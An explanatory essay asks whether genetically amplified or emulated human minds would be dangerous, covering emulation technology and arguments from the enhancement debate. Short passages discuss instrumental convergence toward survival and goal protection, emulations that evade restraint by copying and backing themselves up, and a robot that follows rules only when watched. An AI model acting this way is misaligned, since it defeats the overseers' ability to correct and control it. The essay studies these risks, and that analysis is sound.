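# Would greatly amplified or emulated human minds be dangerous?

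## What amplified and emulated minds are

An amplified mind is a human mind with abilities far beyond the present human range. Proposed ways to create one include choosing or editing the genes of future children, putting implants into living brains, and running a copy of a person's brain as software. Nobody has yet done so by any of these methods. A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. Amplification matters to the study of superintelligence because it could produce one that starts with familiar motives, those of an actual person. People disagree about how reassuring that is. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, counts it in the technology's favour that emulated minds would probably inherit human motives, but notes that humans can be untrustworthy, selfish and cruel.

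Alignment is the degree to which a mind's aims agree with the interests of the people its actions affect. The term comes from artificial intelligence research but also applies to humans. A surgeon who wants her patients to recover is well aligned with them, but being paid per operation may make her slightly less so, because she then has a reason to operate when they don't need it. Making a badly aligned mind smarter doesn't in itself improve its aims, and it usually makes the mind more dangerous.

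Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue the same means. Someone who wants to cure malaria and someone who wants to corner the copper market could both use more money, and both have to stay alive long enough to finish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the thesis widely known, counts survival, resources, better technology and the protection of one's present goals among these means. The thesis does not imply that every mind will pursue them, since an agent can have stronger reasons to refrain.

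### Emulations and partial emulations

Whole brain emulation means scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, turning the scan into a software model, and running the model on a computer, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up the standard roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*, after a workshop at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A mind that runs as such a program is called an emulation, though many authors write "upload" or "em".

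A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation matches them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style and repeat her opinions, but if asked about a childhood event she never wrote down, it will probably make something up. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. The difference matters for safety as well as accuracy, because a program that has only learned a kind person's phrases gives little assurance that it will act kindly in situations those phrases never covered.

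Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success in brain emulation. At a modest level, a program shows recognisably brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep. At a higher level, it shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without copying a particular person. Above that is the individual brain emulation, which keeps most of the memories and skills of the person whose brain it copies. They also list levels for filling a human social role, being conscious and being the same person as the original, but choose not to examine these. The last two are mostly unnecessary for a study of danger, because an emulation that behaves ruthlessly does the same damage whether or not it is conscious.

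In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that engineers can emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they know what its parts are, how they connect and the local rules by which their states change. If so, somebody could copy a person's conscience along with everything else without knowing where in the brain it is or how it works. This is possible only if there is a scale below which finer detail doesn't matter. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put that scale somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells.

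A single emulation running at ordinary speed would be no more able than the person it copies, but it would have a simulated body and run on hardware that somebody else may own. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in such an alien environment.

A partial emulation differs much more from an ordinary person. Sandberg and Bostrom use the term for emulations of subsystems or small volumes of the brain. Here it means any program that reproduces some of what makes a human brain capable without reproducing a whole person. An example would be a program that learned the way the cortex does but had no person's memories or affections. Some writers fear such programs more than complete emulations.

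### Human intelligence amplification

The essay *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines human intelligence amplification as any method that raises a living person's intelligence or makes future people more intelligent than they would otherwise be. It calls amplification "strong" when the gain is roughly 30 or 50 IQ points. IQ scores are scaled to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a gain of 30 points takes an average person to a level that about one person in 44 reaches. A gain of 50 takes them to a level that about one in 2,300 reaches, or more than three million of the world's eight billion people. An average person who gained 50 points would therefore join an existing group, whose behavior can be observed.

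Adding 50 IQ points to a person who already scores 150 would bring them to 200, a score that would be rarer than one in ten billion on the same scale and that no test measures. Even this person would be far from superintelligent, because they would still have one brain running at the usual speed and would need to eat and sleep.

The definition in *HIA and X-risk part 2* includes wisdom, creativity and even empathy in principle, but in practice it covers whatever people can easily measure, which is mostly IQ. It excludes kindness, agreeableness and conscientiousness, so amplification in this sense makes a person more capable without determining what she wants.

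Different arguments about danger depend on different degrees of amplification. At 30 or 50 IQ points, the worries are largely social. In the discussion under TsviBT's *New cause area* (2026), a post in favour of amplification, the commenter titotal imagines that Bulgarians take up genetic amplification and Romanians ban it, and expects the Bulgarians to treat the Romanians as inferiors. This would not require superintelligence. The argument that one mind could overpower everybody else depends on far more amplification, to speeds, numbers or kinds of thought that no human has. Arguments that power corrupts apply to some extent at every degree, because they depend on a person's advantage over her neighbours, and ordinary people have had large advantages over their neighbours before.

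### Speed, number and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance far exceeds anything that exists now. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as humans think better than chimpanzees.

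For speed the arithmetic is simple division and multiplication.

| Speed-up | Subjective time in a calendar year | Calendar time for a subjective year | How long a one-second pause seems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 5 weeks | 10 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 9 hours | 17 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 years | 32 seconds | 12 days |

As the last column shows, a mind a million times faster than those around it can hardly hold a conversation with them. It also has to wait for physical processes, such as growing cell cultures or constructing buildings. Speed helps most in work that consists of thought alone, such as mathematics, programming or planning.

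A thousand copies of one engineer can do a thousand engineer-years of work in a year, but only if the work can be divided into pieces that people can do side by side. Running an emulation faster helps with steps that have to follow one another. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed get through a million subjective person-years in one calendar year. The number of copies can also grow quickly, because each one starts fully trained. If every emulation copies itself once per round, one emulation becomes 1,048,576 after twenty rounds.

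Hardware limits how many emulated minds can run and how fast. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 0.1 petaflop per second of computation (a hundred trillion operations each second) and one to two terabytes of memory. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and a human brain has about 86 billion. If each neuron needed the same computation and memory, a human emulation would need around 1,200 times as much of both, and running it a thousand times faster would multiply the computation by another thousand. The per-neuron figures could be badly off for a faithful emulation, but they suggest that the first emulations would be few and slow, and that an owner with a fixed stock of computers would have to choose between more copies and faster ones.

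Once the hardware exists, it is easy to speed up an emulated mind and make many copies of it, but this does not improve the quality of its thinking. A sped-up copy of a mediocre chess player may still play mediocre chess, even with much more time to think about each move. Genetic changes and implants act on the quality of thinking, and changes to the emulation itself might too.

### What software adds to any human mind

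A person of any intelligence who ran as software could be copied and backed up, which no biological person can be. Sandberg and Bostrom mention "digital immortality" as a possible benefit, since an emulation with a stored copy can survive the loss of the machine it runs on. Backups also mean that less is lost when a copy is deleted, and copies that accept deletion for the group's shared aims would form a superorganism.

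Saved states give an emulation backups, but they also give whoever controls the computer power over it. The controller can stop the emulation, return it to an earlier state and restart it with no memory of what happened in between. An employer could make the same request of an emulation a thousand times, with a different argument each time, and keep the version who agreed.

Editing is the hardest to assess. An emulation's synapses would be numbers in a file, and anyone with access could change them. Changing them well would be harder, because Sandberg and Bostrom assume that people may have working emulations long before they understand them. Early edits would then be trial and error, though a saved state could be restored after a bad edit. The person being edited might also be the one who decides whether an edit was an improvement.

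### The state of the technology

Among animals with legs, work on the fruit fly is the most advanced. FlyWire, a consortium of neuroscientists and volunteers, published a connectome (a complete wiring diagram) of an adult female's brain in October 2024, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synapses. A map of the male's brain and nerve cord followed in September 2026. It covers 166,700 neurons, according to WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

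Only fragments of mammalian brains have been mapped. Zanichelli and colleagues list a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and a similar volume of human cortex, less than a millionth of the brain, in which proofreaders had finished 104 neurons. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would still cost over eight trillion dollars, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace. Recording neural activity lags behind mapping, and by September 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time.

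A wiring diagram, or connectome, also falls well short of a working brain. It gives the number of synapses between two neurons but lacks the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell, as the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026). In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a fly model without these details by giving every neuron the same properties and scaling all the connections by one constant, which they found by trial and error. The model still predicts which neurons respond to a taste of sugar and identifies circuits for feeding and grooming. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classifies it as a whole-brain model, though one with highly simplified neurons.

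A second fly model covers vision. It takes the wiring of 64 cell types from the connectome, and its makers trained the remaining 734 parameters to estimate how a scene moves. According to *FlyHack* (2026), the trained networks predict the responses of many cell types even though nobody fitted them to neural recordings. This is good evidence that wiring carries a lot of information about function, but weaker evidence that the model works by the same mechanisms as the fly's visual system. *FlyHack* tests how much conclusions about mechanism change with the choice of comparison model or trained network.

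Models of this kind mostly leave out neuromodulation, the way chemicals such as dopamine change how whole circuits behave, and Shiu's model uses a fixed map that does not learn. These gaps matter for the question of danger because neuromodulation and learning have much to do with people's mood, attachment and temper. A human model without them might keep much of the person's ability but lose much of their character. Nobody knows whether an imperfect human upload would lose its alignment or its capabilities first, a question one commenter raises under *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*.

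That essay replies to the boldest claim so far. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds, and its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* also reported a plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon had connected Shiu's brain model to an existing model of a fly's body. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds, and a program reads a few hand-picked neurons and converts their activity into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers in the body model, which could already walk and groom, then produce the movements. The setup lacked the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that coordinate a real fly's legs. A short script with rules like "if dust, groom" would have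 produced much the same video.

Specialists who have written about the claim that a fruit fly has been uploaded reject it. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the test of an emulation is whether its internal activity matches the animal's, and that reaching the food proves little. Mineault, writing in September after a wave of popular demos built on the male connectome, also says that nobody has uploaded a fly. *The digital sphinx*, from the University of Washington, describes attaching a model of a worm's 302-neuron nervous system to a fly's body and training the connecting layers until the body walked. One reviewer objected that this was not entirely meaningless, since worm circuits produce rhythms and walking needs one. Even so, a walking body cannot show which animal's nervous system is controlling it.

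Biological amplification is nearer and much weaker. Companies already screen embryos so that parents can lower their children's risk of disease, and the same method can in principle select for intelligence. Selection can only pick among the embryos a couple has, so its effect is limited by how much siblings differ and how well anyone can predict intelligence from genes. TsviBT still thinks that reprogenetics, the wider set of techniques for choosing a future child's genes, is the most likely route to strong amplification, and wants far more money spent on it. A child born today would also have to grow up before doing serious research, which TsviBT estimates would take 15 to 20 years and a critic in the same discussion estimates would take 20 to 25. Neuralink's first patient, a paralysed man who received his brain implant in 2024, used it to move a cursor by thought. The implant restored an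 ability he had lost, but no published trial has shown that an implant raises a healthy person's general intelligence.

### Two separate questions

There are no amplified minds to observe, so any claim about how one would behave is an inference. One question is whether a particular person, sped up a thousandfold or copied a million times, would harm other people. The evidence comes from human psychology and history, and from arguments about how far either still applies when the circumstances change so much.

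The other question is what the human case shows about minds that are not human. An answer to the first question may not apply to them. Suppose an emulated nurse would stay gentle however fast she ran. If her gentleness came from feelings that evolution and upbringing gave her, it is no evidence about a machine shaped by neither. If she instead became dangerous because of great capability itself, that would be stronger evidence about other superintelligences, because capability is the one thing she would certainly share with them. If the cause was an old human desire for status, the machine might well lack that too.

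## The argument that a vastly more capable human would harm others

The case against amplifying a person starts from an unflattering view of why people behave well. An accountant who has never stolen from a client may be honest, or she may expect the auditors to catch her, and her clean record doesn't show which. If she became far cleverer than every auditor, only her honesty would protect the clients. In general form, the argument runs:

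1. People refrain from harming others partly because they could not get away with it.
2. Great amplification would let a person get away with it.
3. The inner restraints that remain, such as sympathy, conscience and caution, are too weak or too rare to do the job alone.
4. So a greatly amplified person would probably do serious harm.

Premise 1 is easy to accept because it would hold even if fear of punishment settled only one decision in a hundred. Premise 2 depends on everybody else's abilities as well as the amplified person's, since a burglar gains little from being ten times cleverer if the police are too. Premise 3 combines two claims with different consequences. If inner restraints are too weak in most people, it hardly matters who is amplified, but if only a small minority lack them, a careful choice would remove much of the danger, provided that somebody can make and enforce that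 choice.

Being unable to "get away with it" can also mean either fearing punishment or lacking the power to do much harm. The accountant fears prison, but a furious man with no weapon may not be thinking about prison, and his neighbours are safe mostly because he can't do much damage. Amplification would remove that protection too, which matters most for harm that nobody intends.

### Five routes to harm

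An amplified human might harm others through malice, self-interest, indifference, paternalism or error. Suppose an amplified woman gains control of a river with a village on its banks. She might flood the village because she hates the people in it. She might divert the water to cool her computers, knowing that the villagers' crops will fail. She might build a reservoir without asking whether anyone lives there. She might move the villagers to a city against their will because she is sure they will be healthier there. Or she might build a dam to protect them and misjudge the rock underneath it.

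The villagers are harmed in each case, but different things could have protected them. The threat of prison might stop her from acting on hatred or greed. It does much less to prevent a faulty dam, because she doesn't expect the dam to fail. Kindness counters malice, self-interest and indifference, but it can motivate paternalism and doesn't prevent engineering mistakes, so choosing a kind person to amplify is only part of an answer.

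In Gizmodo's *Is human super-intelligence a bad idea?*, the philosopher Mark Walker worries about people who become brilliant at physics and mathematics but lack the virtues to match. They might use their intelligence for evil ends, become pig-headed and overconfident, or lose touch with ordinary people, as the superhuman Dr. Manhattan does in *Watchmen*. Walker thinks enhancement might work if it also increased self-reflection and modesty, but he says nobody knows what would result from tampering with one kind of intelligence.

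*Would you kill a superintelligent baby?* presents a thought experiment about an innocent human newborn who might grow up to dominate humanity as humans dominate less intelligent species. The set-up does not depend on what the child wants. The comparison with other species suggests that she might harm people out of indifference, since people who wipe out a kind of beetle usually want the land and have nothing against the beetles. But the comparison relies on premise 3 without stating it. The child would have human parents, learn to talk from people and be able to understand what they told her, whereas humans have no such ties to beetles. The argument has to settle whether those ties would be enough to prevent indifference.

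### Slavery, slaughter and the reply from institutions

In *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), the bioethicists Annas, Andrews and Isasi called for an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They feared that such changes would create a new species whose members regarded ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". They also feared that ordinary humans might foresee this and kill members of the new species first.

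The fear is that either group could attack first. If ordinary people expect to be enslaved, they have a reason to attack, and enhanced people who know that have a reason to attack even sooner. A war could begin this way without hatred on either side. Annas and his co-authors rely mainly on a version of premise 3, that sympathy would not extend from one species to another. Their argument depends less on premise 2, because a group that can rewrite the law doesn't have to evade it to enslave another group.

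*Creating superhumans, disrupting human nature* (Kornienko, 2025), a later critique, separates this claim that enhancement endangers the species from the more common complaints about fairness and the relation between parents and children. The best-known reply, *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005), points out that there is always some risk that one group will decide another is fit for slavery, and that societies have laws and institutions to prevent it. These institutions already work among people of very unequal strength, health and talent, so adding some enhanced people need not break them.

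He also doubted that there would be two separate species. People would probably have many enhancements to varying degrees, and the least enhanced would overlap with the most able unenhanced people. He compared a pact of the enhanced against everyone else to the tallest 90 percent of the population ganging up to kill or enslave the shortest 10 percent, which they could in principle do today but don't.

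The example of height is a little too reassuring, because people don't organise politically by height as they do by religion, ancestry and language. Majorities have attacked minorities over all three. Enhancement would be more like height if everybody had a different amount of it, as Bostrom expects, and more like ancestry if whole nations or families took it up while others refused, as in titotal's scenario of Bulgarians and Romanians.

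Bostrom also limits his reply to people who remain within reach of the law. If a being were so capable that it, or a small group like it, could take over the planet, he says its creator would be obliged to make sure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. He therefore rejects premise 2 for modest enhancement but accepts it for the most extreme kind, where the creator must show that premise 3 is false of that particular mind.

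### If harming is easier than helping

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that enhancement could be disastrous even if nobody became superintelligent. They observed that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. A man with a gun can kill twenty strangers in a few minutes, but hardly anyone has the chance to save twenty lives that fast. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, which would put weapons of mass destruction within more people's reach. They therefore wanted moral enhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other methods that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Gordon and Ragonese conclude from this argument in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that if safe moral enhancement is a long way off, there is at least one good reason to oppose further cognitive enhancement in the meantime.

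This argument holds even if most people are decent, because it needs only a small minority who are not. Persson has also made a broader claim about the decent majority, that common-sense morality evolved in small societies with primitive technology and becomes much more demanding once people's actions can affect the whole world for centuries. The danger in this case is closer to indifference than to malice.

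The risk of mass destruction depends heavily on how many people are able to cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million wants to cause it, or 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. Suppose also that these people are no more or less likely than anyone else to be able to.

| Share of people able | Number able | Expected number both willing and able | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
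| 1 in 1,000,000 | 8,000 | 0.008 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | 0.08 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8,000,000 | 8 | over 99.9% |

People are no more wicked in the bottom row of the table than in the top row. If one person in a thousand were able to cause mass destruction, moral enhancement would have to cut the number who want to from 8,000 to 8 to bring the expected number who both want to and can back to 0.008.

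The multiplication assumes that the 8,000 willing people are as likely as anyone else to have the ability. They may be less likely, because someone who wants to kill millions may be too disturbed to finish a degree or keep a laboratory job. If they were a tenth as likely as others to acquire the ability, the expected number in the bottom row would be 0.8 rather than 8. But some of them might seek out the training in order to kill, and if that made the group ten times more likely than others to have the ability, the number would be 80. Amplification could also change what people want. The example also ignores the police and assumes that everyone acts alone, though a willing person with money might hire able people who don't know what the work is for.

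The example also shows that Persson and Savulescu's argument has rather little bearing on a single amplified mind. If somebody amplified one person chosen at random, the chance of choosing one of the 8,000 would be one in a million. Greed, carelessness and excessive certainty about what is good for other people matter more in that case, because they are more common.

TsviBT (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, accepts that hurting is easier than helping but draws the opposite conclusion. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but an operation that helps requires knowing where to cut and what to do afterwards. Likewise, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than getting usable energy out of it. If a lack of ideas limits good outcomes but not bad ones, more intelligence should help good projects more than bad ones.

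That seems right where the harmful act is already easy. It seems less right for something like an engineered epidemic, where people are protected by others' lack of ability, and more intelligence would weaken that protection. A single successful epidemic could also outweigh the good done by a great many cures.

TsviBT has a separate argument against premise 2. He thinks societies usually work because a strong moral majority restrains the people who deviate from it. A few people might escape this restraint if only they had access to amplification, but wide access would also make the majority better at restraining them. So he makes his defence conditional on wide access.

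*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists some worries that would remain even then, though TsviBT does not endorse everything he lists. Society may be worse at noticing when amplified people are lying or mistaken, because it has no experience with people like them, and it may find it harder to punish them. People who choose amplification for themselves might also be more reckless than average, since they will have ignored the reasons for caution. These are milder versions of premise 2, and they could apply to a gain of 30 or 50 IQ points.

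Other replies to Persson and Savulescu concern the harm that waiting could do. Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, objects that moral enhancement requires a good deal more science, and that cognitive enhancement is a likely way to get it. Holding back cognitive enhancement might therefore prevent people from ever achieving moral enhancement. John Harris objects that people would die during a delay whom faster progress would have saved. Gordon and Ragonese extend his objection to the research on which moral enhancement depends, much as Fenton does. These objections show that a policy of waiting would also harm people and could defeat its own purpose, but they don't show that more intelligent people would be harmless.

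Harris also attacks premise 3, since he believes that cognitive enhancement alone would do most of what is needed to make people behave morally. But people often know what they ought to do and don't do it. The surgeon who is paid per operation may already know that her patient doesn't need one.

### Humans are not aligned with one another

Dearnaley (2023), in *3. Uploading*, applies the argument to emulations and reaches a harsher conclusion than anyone in the enhancement debate. He argues that someone can have human desires, as Stalin did, without caring much about anyone else's, so people are wrong to assume that an emulation would be safe because it has human values. He adds that people would never have invented locks or the police if they were aligned with one another.

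Dearnaley's argument needs all three premises, and he defends each. For premise 1, he cites locks and police as evidence. For premise 2, he notes that legal systems were built to control people of ordinary ability and often fail even at that, since in most places the police solve a surprisingly small share of crimes short of murder. An emulation could run faster than its pursuers, back itself up and make copies, so he thinks even mildly superhuman abilities would be dangerous in a criminal or in anyone whom power can corrupt. For premise 3, he grants that most people have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, and that they are less badly misaligned than a machine that cares only about paperclips. But he doesn't trust even the best of them with superhuman power, because a very moral person might take the paternalist route and start to manage everybody else's life.

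A lock is worth buying even if only one neighbour in a thousand is a thief, so the use of locks is evidence that some people steal, but not that most would. Historical autocrats are more direct evidence of what people do with great power, though Dearnaley admits that they may be a biased sample.

Dearnaley's standard for alignment is also very high. In his sense, a truly aligned agent has no self-interested desires and wants only what is best for the people it serves. Even devoted parents don't meet this standard, and he compares such an agent to an angel. But a person can fail to meet it without being a threat to anyone. A woman who would rather spend her fortune on her own children than on strangers is not aligned with the strangers, but they have little to fear from her unless what she wants for her children has to come from them. To show that an unaligned amplified person would be dangerous,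 Dearnaley needs a further claim about what that person would want and how much of it they would have to take from others. His claim is that dictators want power, security and admiration as well as palaces, and rarely retire.

Another of his arguments doesn't depend on what the typical person is like. He argues that emulations would not be aligned with each other and would compete to improve themselves. Somebody who had upgraded to an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a Stalin who had reached 10,000. (The numbers only mean that one mind is far ahead of the other.) Even a thousand decent competitors would be no protection if the winner were ruthless. The argument holds only if a single winner can dominate the rest and nobody can stop the race.

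A commenter under the essay points out that whoever runs the hardware might be able to stop dangerous emulations by powering them down or copying them less often. This makes an emulation easier to restrain than a biological genius, until it controls its own computers. Dearnaley wants society to forbid most of an emulation's digital advantages or attach drawbacks to them, such as a loss of mental privacy. He would rather have a well-aligned artificial superintelligence, at least twice as smart as the smartest emulation, enforce the law than rely on human controllers.

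Dearnaley considers emulation more dangerous than artificial intelligence because engineers could in principle build a machine with no selfish desires, whereas making a person equally selfless would be technically harder and would require the agreement of every person involved. He doesn't claim that a human mind is worse than an arbitrary machine. Someone more pessimistic than Dearnaley about aligning machines can accept most of his reasoning and still prefer emulation. Another commenter disputes that aligning an emulation would be technically harder, arguing that researchers with full access to an emulated brain, guided by neuroscience, might get something better aligned than an artificial network they know much less about. The commenter concedes that enslaving and experimenting on a human-like mind would be dystopian.

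TsviBT also considers emulation risky, though he compares it with biological amplification rather than with AI. His main fear, in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is that an emulation wouldn't be quite human. The structures beneath the cortex have much to do with what a person values, but they are more varied than the cortex and so harder to model. Engineers would fill in missing details by trying things until the program worked, and the resulting mind might have distorted or alien values. Better scanning would address much of this concern, but not Dearnaley's argument, which assumes a faithful copy.

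### Good people and large mistakes

Suppose that a kind friend became ten times more intelligent, or gained the power to stop time for everything except herself and her laptop. The world would not necessarily be better off. People do limited damage now partly because most of their plans achieve little, and the good and bad effects largely cancel out. If the friend's plans usually succeeded, a small misjudgment about what other people need could do great harm before anyone corrected it.

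Rulers whose grand schemes ended in disaster, such as Stalin with the collectivisation of farming, offer only limited support for this argument, because it is often hard to tell whether they meant well. They also had far more power than their subjects but were no better at predicting what their schemes would do. The friend would have more power and more foresight, so the argument depends on which would grow faster.

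An optimist can respond by asking whether it would be safer to make the friend ten times less intelligent. TsviBT applies this reversal test to humanity as a whole. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would lower existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential). It would be an odd coincidence if the present level of intelligence were the safest, so raising it probably helps.

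A pessimist can answer the reversal test by accepting that less intelligence would be safer, since chimpanzees are in no danger of inventing something that wipes them out. TsviBT's *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests a less drastic answer, that the present level might be special because laws and customs have adapted to it. The test also fits a whole population better than it fits one person, because if everybody becomes more intelligent, others can still catch any one person's mistakes.

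The problem of error is more serious if the friend lives much longer. A kind person who runs as software for a million subjective years, with the power to rearrange the solar system, could destroy everyone by mistake when a small physics experiment goes wrong. She could also merge all of humanity into a single mind because her calculations favour it, without asking ordinary people because they are too slow for her to bother. The merger would be paternalism, and might also be a mistake.

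Even a small yearly chance of a fatal mistake could add up to a large one over many subjective years. If the chance is *p* in each year, the chance of at least one fatal mistake in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a million and *n* at a million, that is 63 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent over the same million years, she would have to hold *p* to about one in a hundred million.

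But the formula assumes that she never gets better at avoiding mistakes. If her chance of a fatal mistake is one in a thousand in her first century and halves every century after that, the total stays below two in a thousand however long she lives. The danger also comes from risky acts, not the passing of time, so she could spend most of her life on mathematics, where mistakes don't kill anyone. The thought experiment shows that someone who performs an enormous number of risky acts needs an extraordinarily low error rate to avoid killing anyone, but not that a superintelligent person would fail to achieve one.

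Foresight may improve with intelligence. TsviBT argues that people who understand a distant danger well feel it as near and concrete. For example, someone who understands exponential growth well can be alarmed by a pandemic's first thousand cases. He grants that very intelligent people can also convince themselves of falsehoods, but thinks this gets harder as the danger becomes more vivid to them.

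One worry is that amplification would increase people's abilities without improving their judgment. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, TsviBT illustrates this with a three-year-old who suddenly has the strength of an adult. The result would be disastrous unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, even though the child is no more malicious than any other three-year-old. The analogy works for errors of impulse, but strength is clearly separate from self-control, whereas intelligence may not be separate from judgment. TsviBT himself argues in the first part of the essay that wisdom and judgment are difficult cognitive tasks, which more brainpower should help with.

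A commenter on the second part finds the evidence so far discouraging. The commenter first estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, then lowered the figure, and says almost none of them are trying to do anything about the risk from AI. The commenter infers that strategic competence increases surprisingly little with intelligence. This argument will persuade only those who already think a wise person would work on that problem. Many of the 11 million may have considered it and disagreed, or may have other obligations. Even if the inference is right, it concerns people at the top of the present range, and a mind far beyond that range might or might not have much better judgment than any of them.

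## What keeps people from harming others, and whether it would last

A shop assistant is alone with an open till and takes nothing. She may be afraid of the camera, or she may like the owner and not want to hurt him. Perhaps she couldn't bear her sister knowing she had stolen, or just believes that stealing is wrong. Most people probably have all these motives to some degree. Great amplification would remove her fear of the camera, so the argument for danger depends on premise 3, that the inner restraints are too weak or too rare.

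### Four accounts of restraint

The most cynical account is that people are mainly selfish and behave well because others would punish them. If so, amplification would end that restraint as soon as a person could outwit or overpower the punishers. *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) reports a series of experiments with 14,034 people that tested this account by removing the threat of punishment. Each participant moved a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second, and the instructions gave the rule that they should wait for green. Waiting cost them about half their money. They were alone and anonymous, and jumping the light hurt nobody. Even so, 70 per cent waited, or 58 per cent of those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked.

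In a later experiment the researchers added further reasons to wait, one at a time.

| Situation | Selfish people who would wait | People who did wait |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and anonymous, nobody harmed | 0% | 55% |
| Jumping the light also cancels a $1 gift to the Red Cross | 0% | 61% |
| As above, with a 10% chance of losing all the money for jumping | 0% | 62% |
| As above, but with a 90% chance | 100% | 78% |

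The middle column assumes that people care only about their average winnings. Fear of punishment plainly wasn't the main reason these participants obeyed, although a strong threat raised obedience by 16 percentage points. But a rule about a pretend traffic light is very different from a rule against harming people, and an amplified mind could gain far more by breaking rules than these participants could. A cynic can also point out that about two in five people broke the rule once they understood that obeying it cost them money and that nobody would know if they broke it.

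The second account is that people care about others for their own sake. Amplification would leave this motive in place and give the person more means to help those she cares about, but it would not by itself increase their number. Gächter and colleagues note that in dictator games, where one player divides a sum of money with a stranger who has no say, players give up an average of 28 per cent of what they could have kept. The threat to the Red Cross gift raised obedience by only seven points, perhaps because a dollar for a charity is less moving than a person in distress.

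According to the third account, people want others to approve of them. This motive can work without witnesses, because people can imagine what others would think. Gächter and colleagues asked some participants what they would do if various shares of other people disapproved of jumping the light. 35 per cent chose to wait when fewer than a fifth disapproved, and 56 per cent when more than four fifths did. The people who disapproved could neither see nor punish the participants. Amplification might change whose approval a person wants without weakening the desire for approval.

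On the fourth account, people follow rules they have internalized. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes psychological mechanisms by which people learn the rules around them, follow them and punish those who break them, often quickly and without deliberation. This restraint seems the most likely to outlast a great increase in power, because it doesn't depend on how others react. In the traffic light experiments, about a fifth of participants waited regardless of what they were told about others' opinions or behaviour, while about three in ten always jumped the light. Amplification could still weaken this restraint. The rules a child learns don't cover whether one may restart a colleague's emulation from last week's backup because she has become difficult to work with. A cleverer person may also be better at finding reasons why a rule doesn't apply to her.

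### Byrnes's account of sympathy and pride

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain produces motives, traces most of the inner restraints to two inborn drives. He starts from reinforcement learning, in which a system comes to want and repeat what has brought it reward. He thinks the brain has dozens of built-in reward signals. For example, pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. Some signals depend on what other people seem to feel.

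Suppose a boy shows his aunt a drawing. If he is fond of her, her happiness feels good to him and her distress feels bad, whatever caused it. Byrnes calls this Sympathy Reward, and through it the boy learns to want his aunt to be happy. If her pleasure is about him and his drawing, it also triggers what Byrnes calls Approval Reward. People know the results of this signal as pride and shame. It is strongest when the two are paying attention to each other, but it also comes to fire in similar situations, including when he only imagines what she would think. By adulthood, Byrnes guesses, it fires thousands of times a day, often with nobody else in the room.

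Byrnes expects that if an engineer secretly pressed a reward button whenever she noticed a robot following a rule, the robot would come to want her to notice it following rules, and would have no reason to follow them when she wasn't watching. The boy's reward, by contrast, comes from inside his own head and responds to his thoughts, so he can't hide a shameful plan from it as he could from his aunt.

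Byrnes also uses this to explain why people have desires about their own desires, as when someone wants a cigarette but wishes she didn't. In his view, people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols, and regard the rest as urges. A ruthless pursuer of a goal, meaning an agent that judges every action by whether it brings the goal closer, has no such separate standard. If it wants to cure cancer, it also wants to keep wanting to, because that makes a cure more likely. People are more relaxed about their goals changing, since changing a goal can be as admirable as keeping it.

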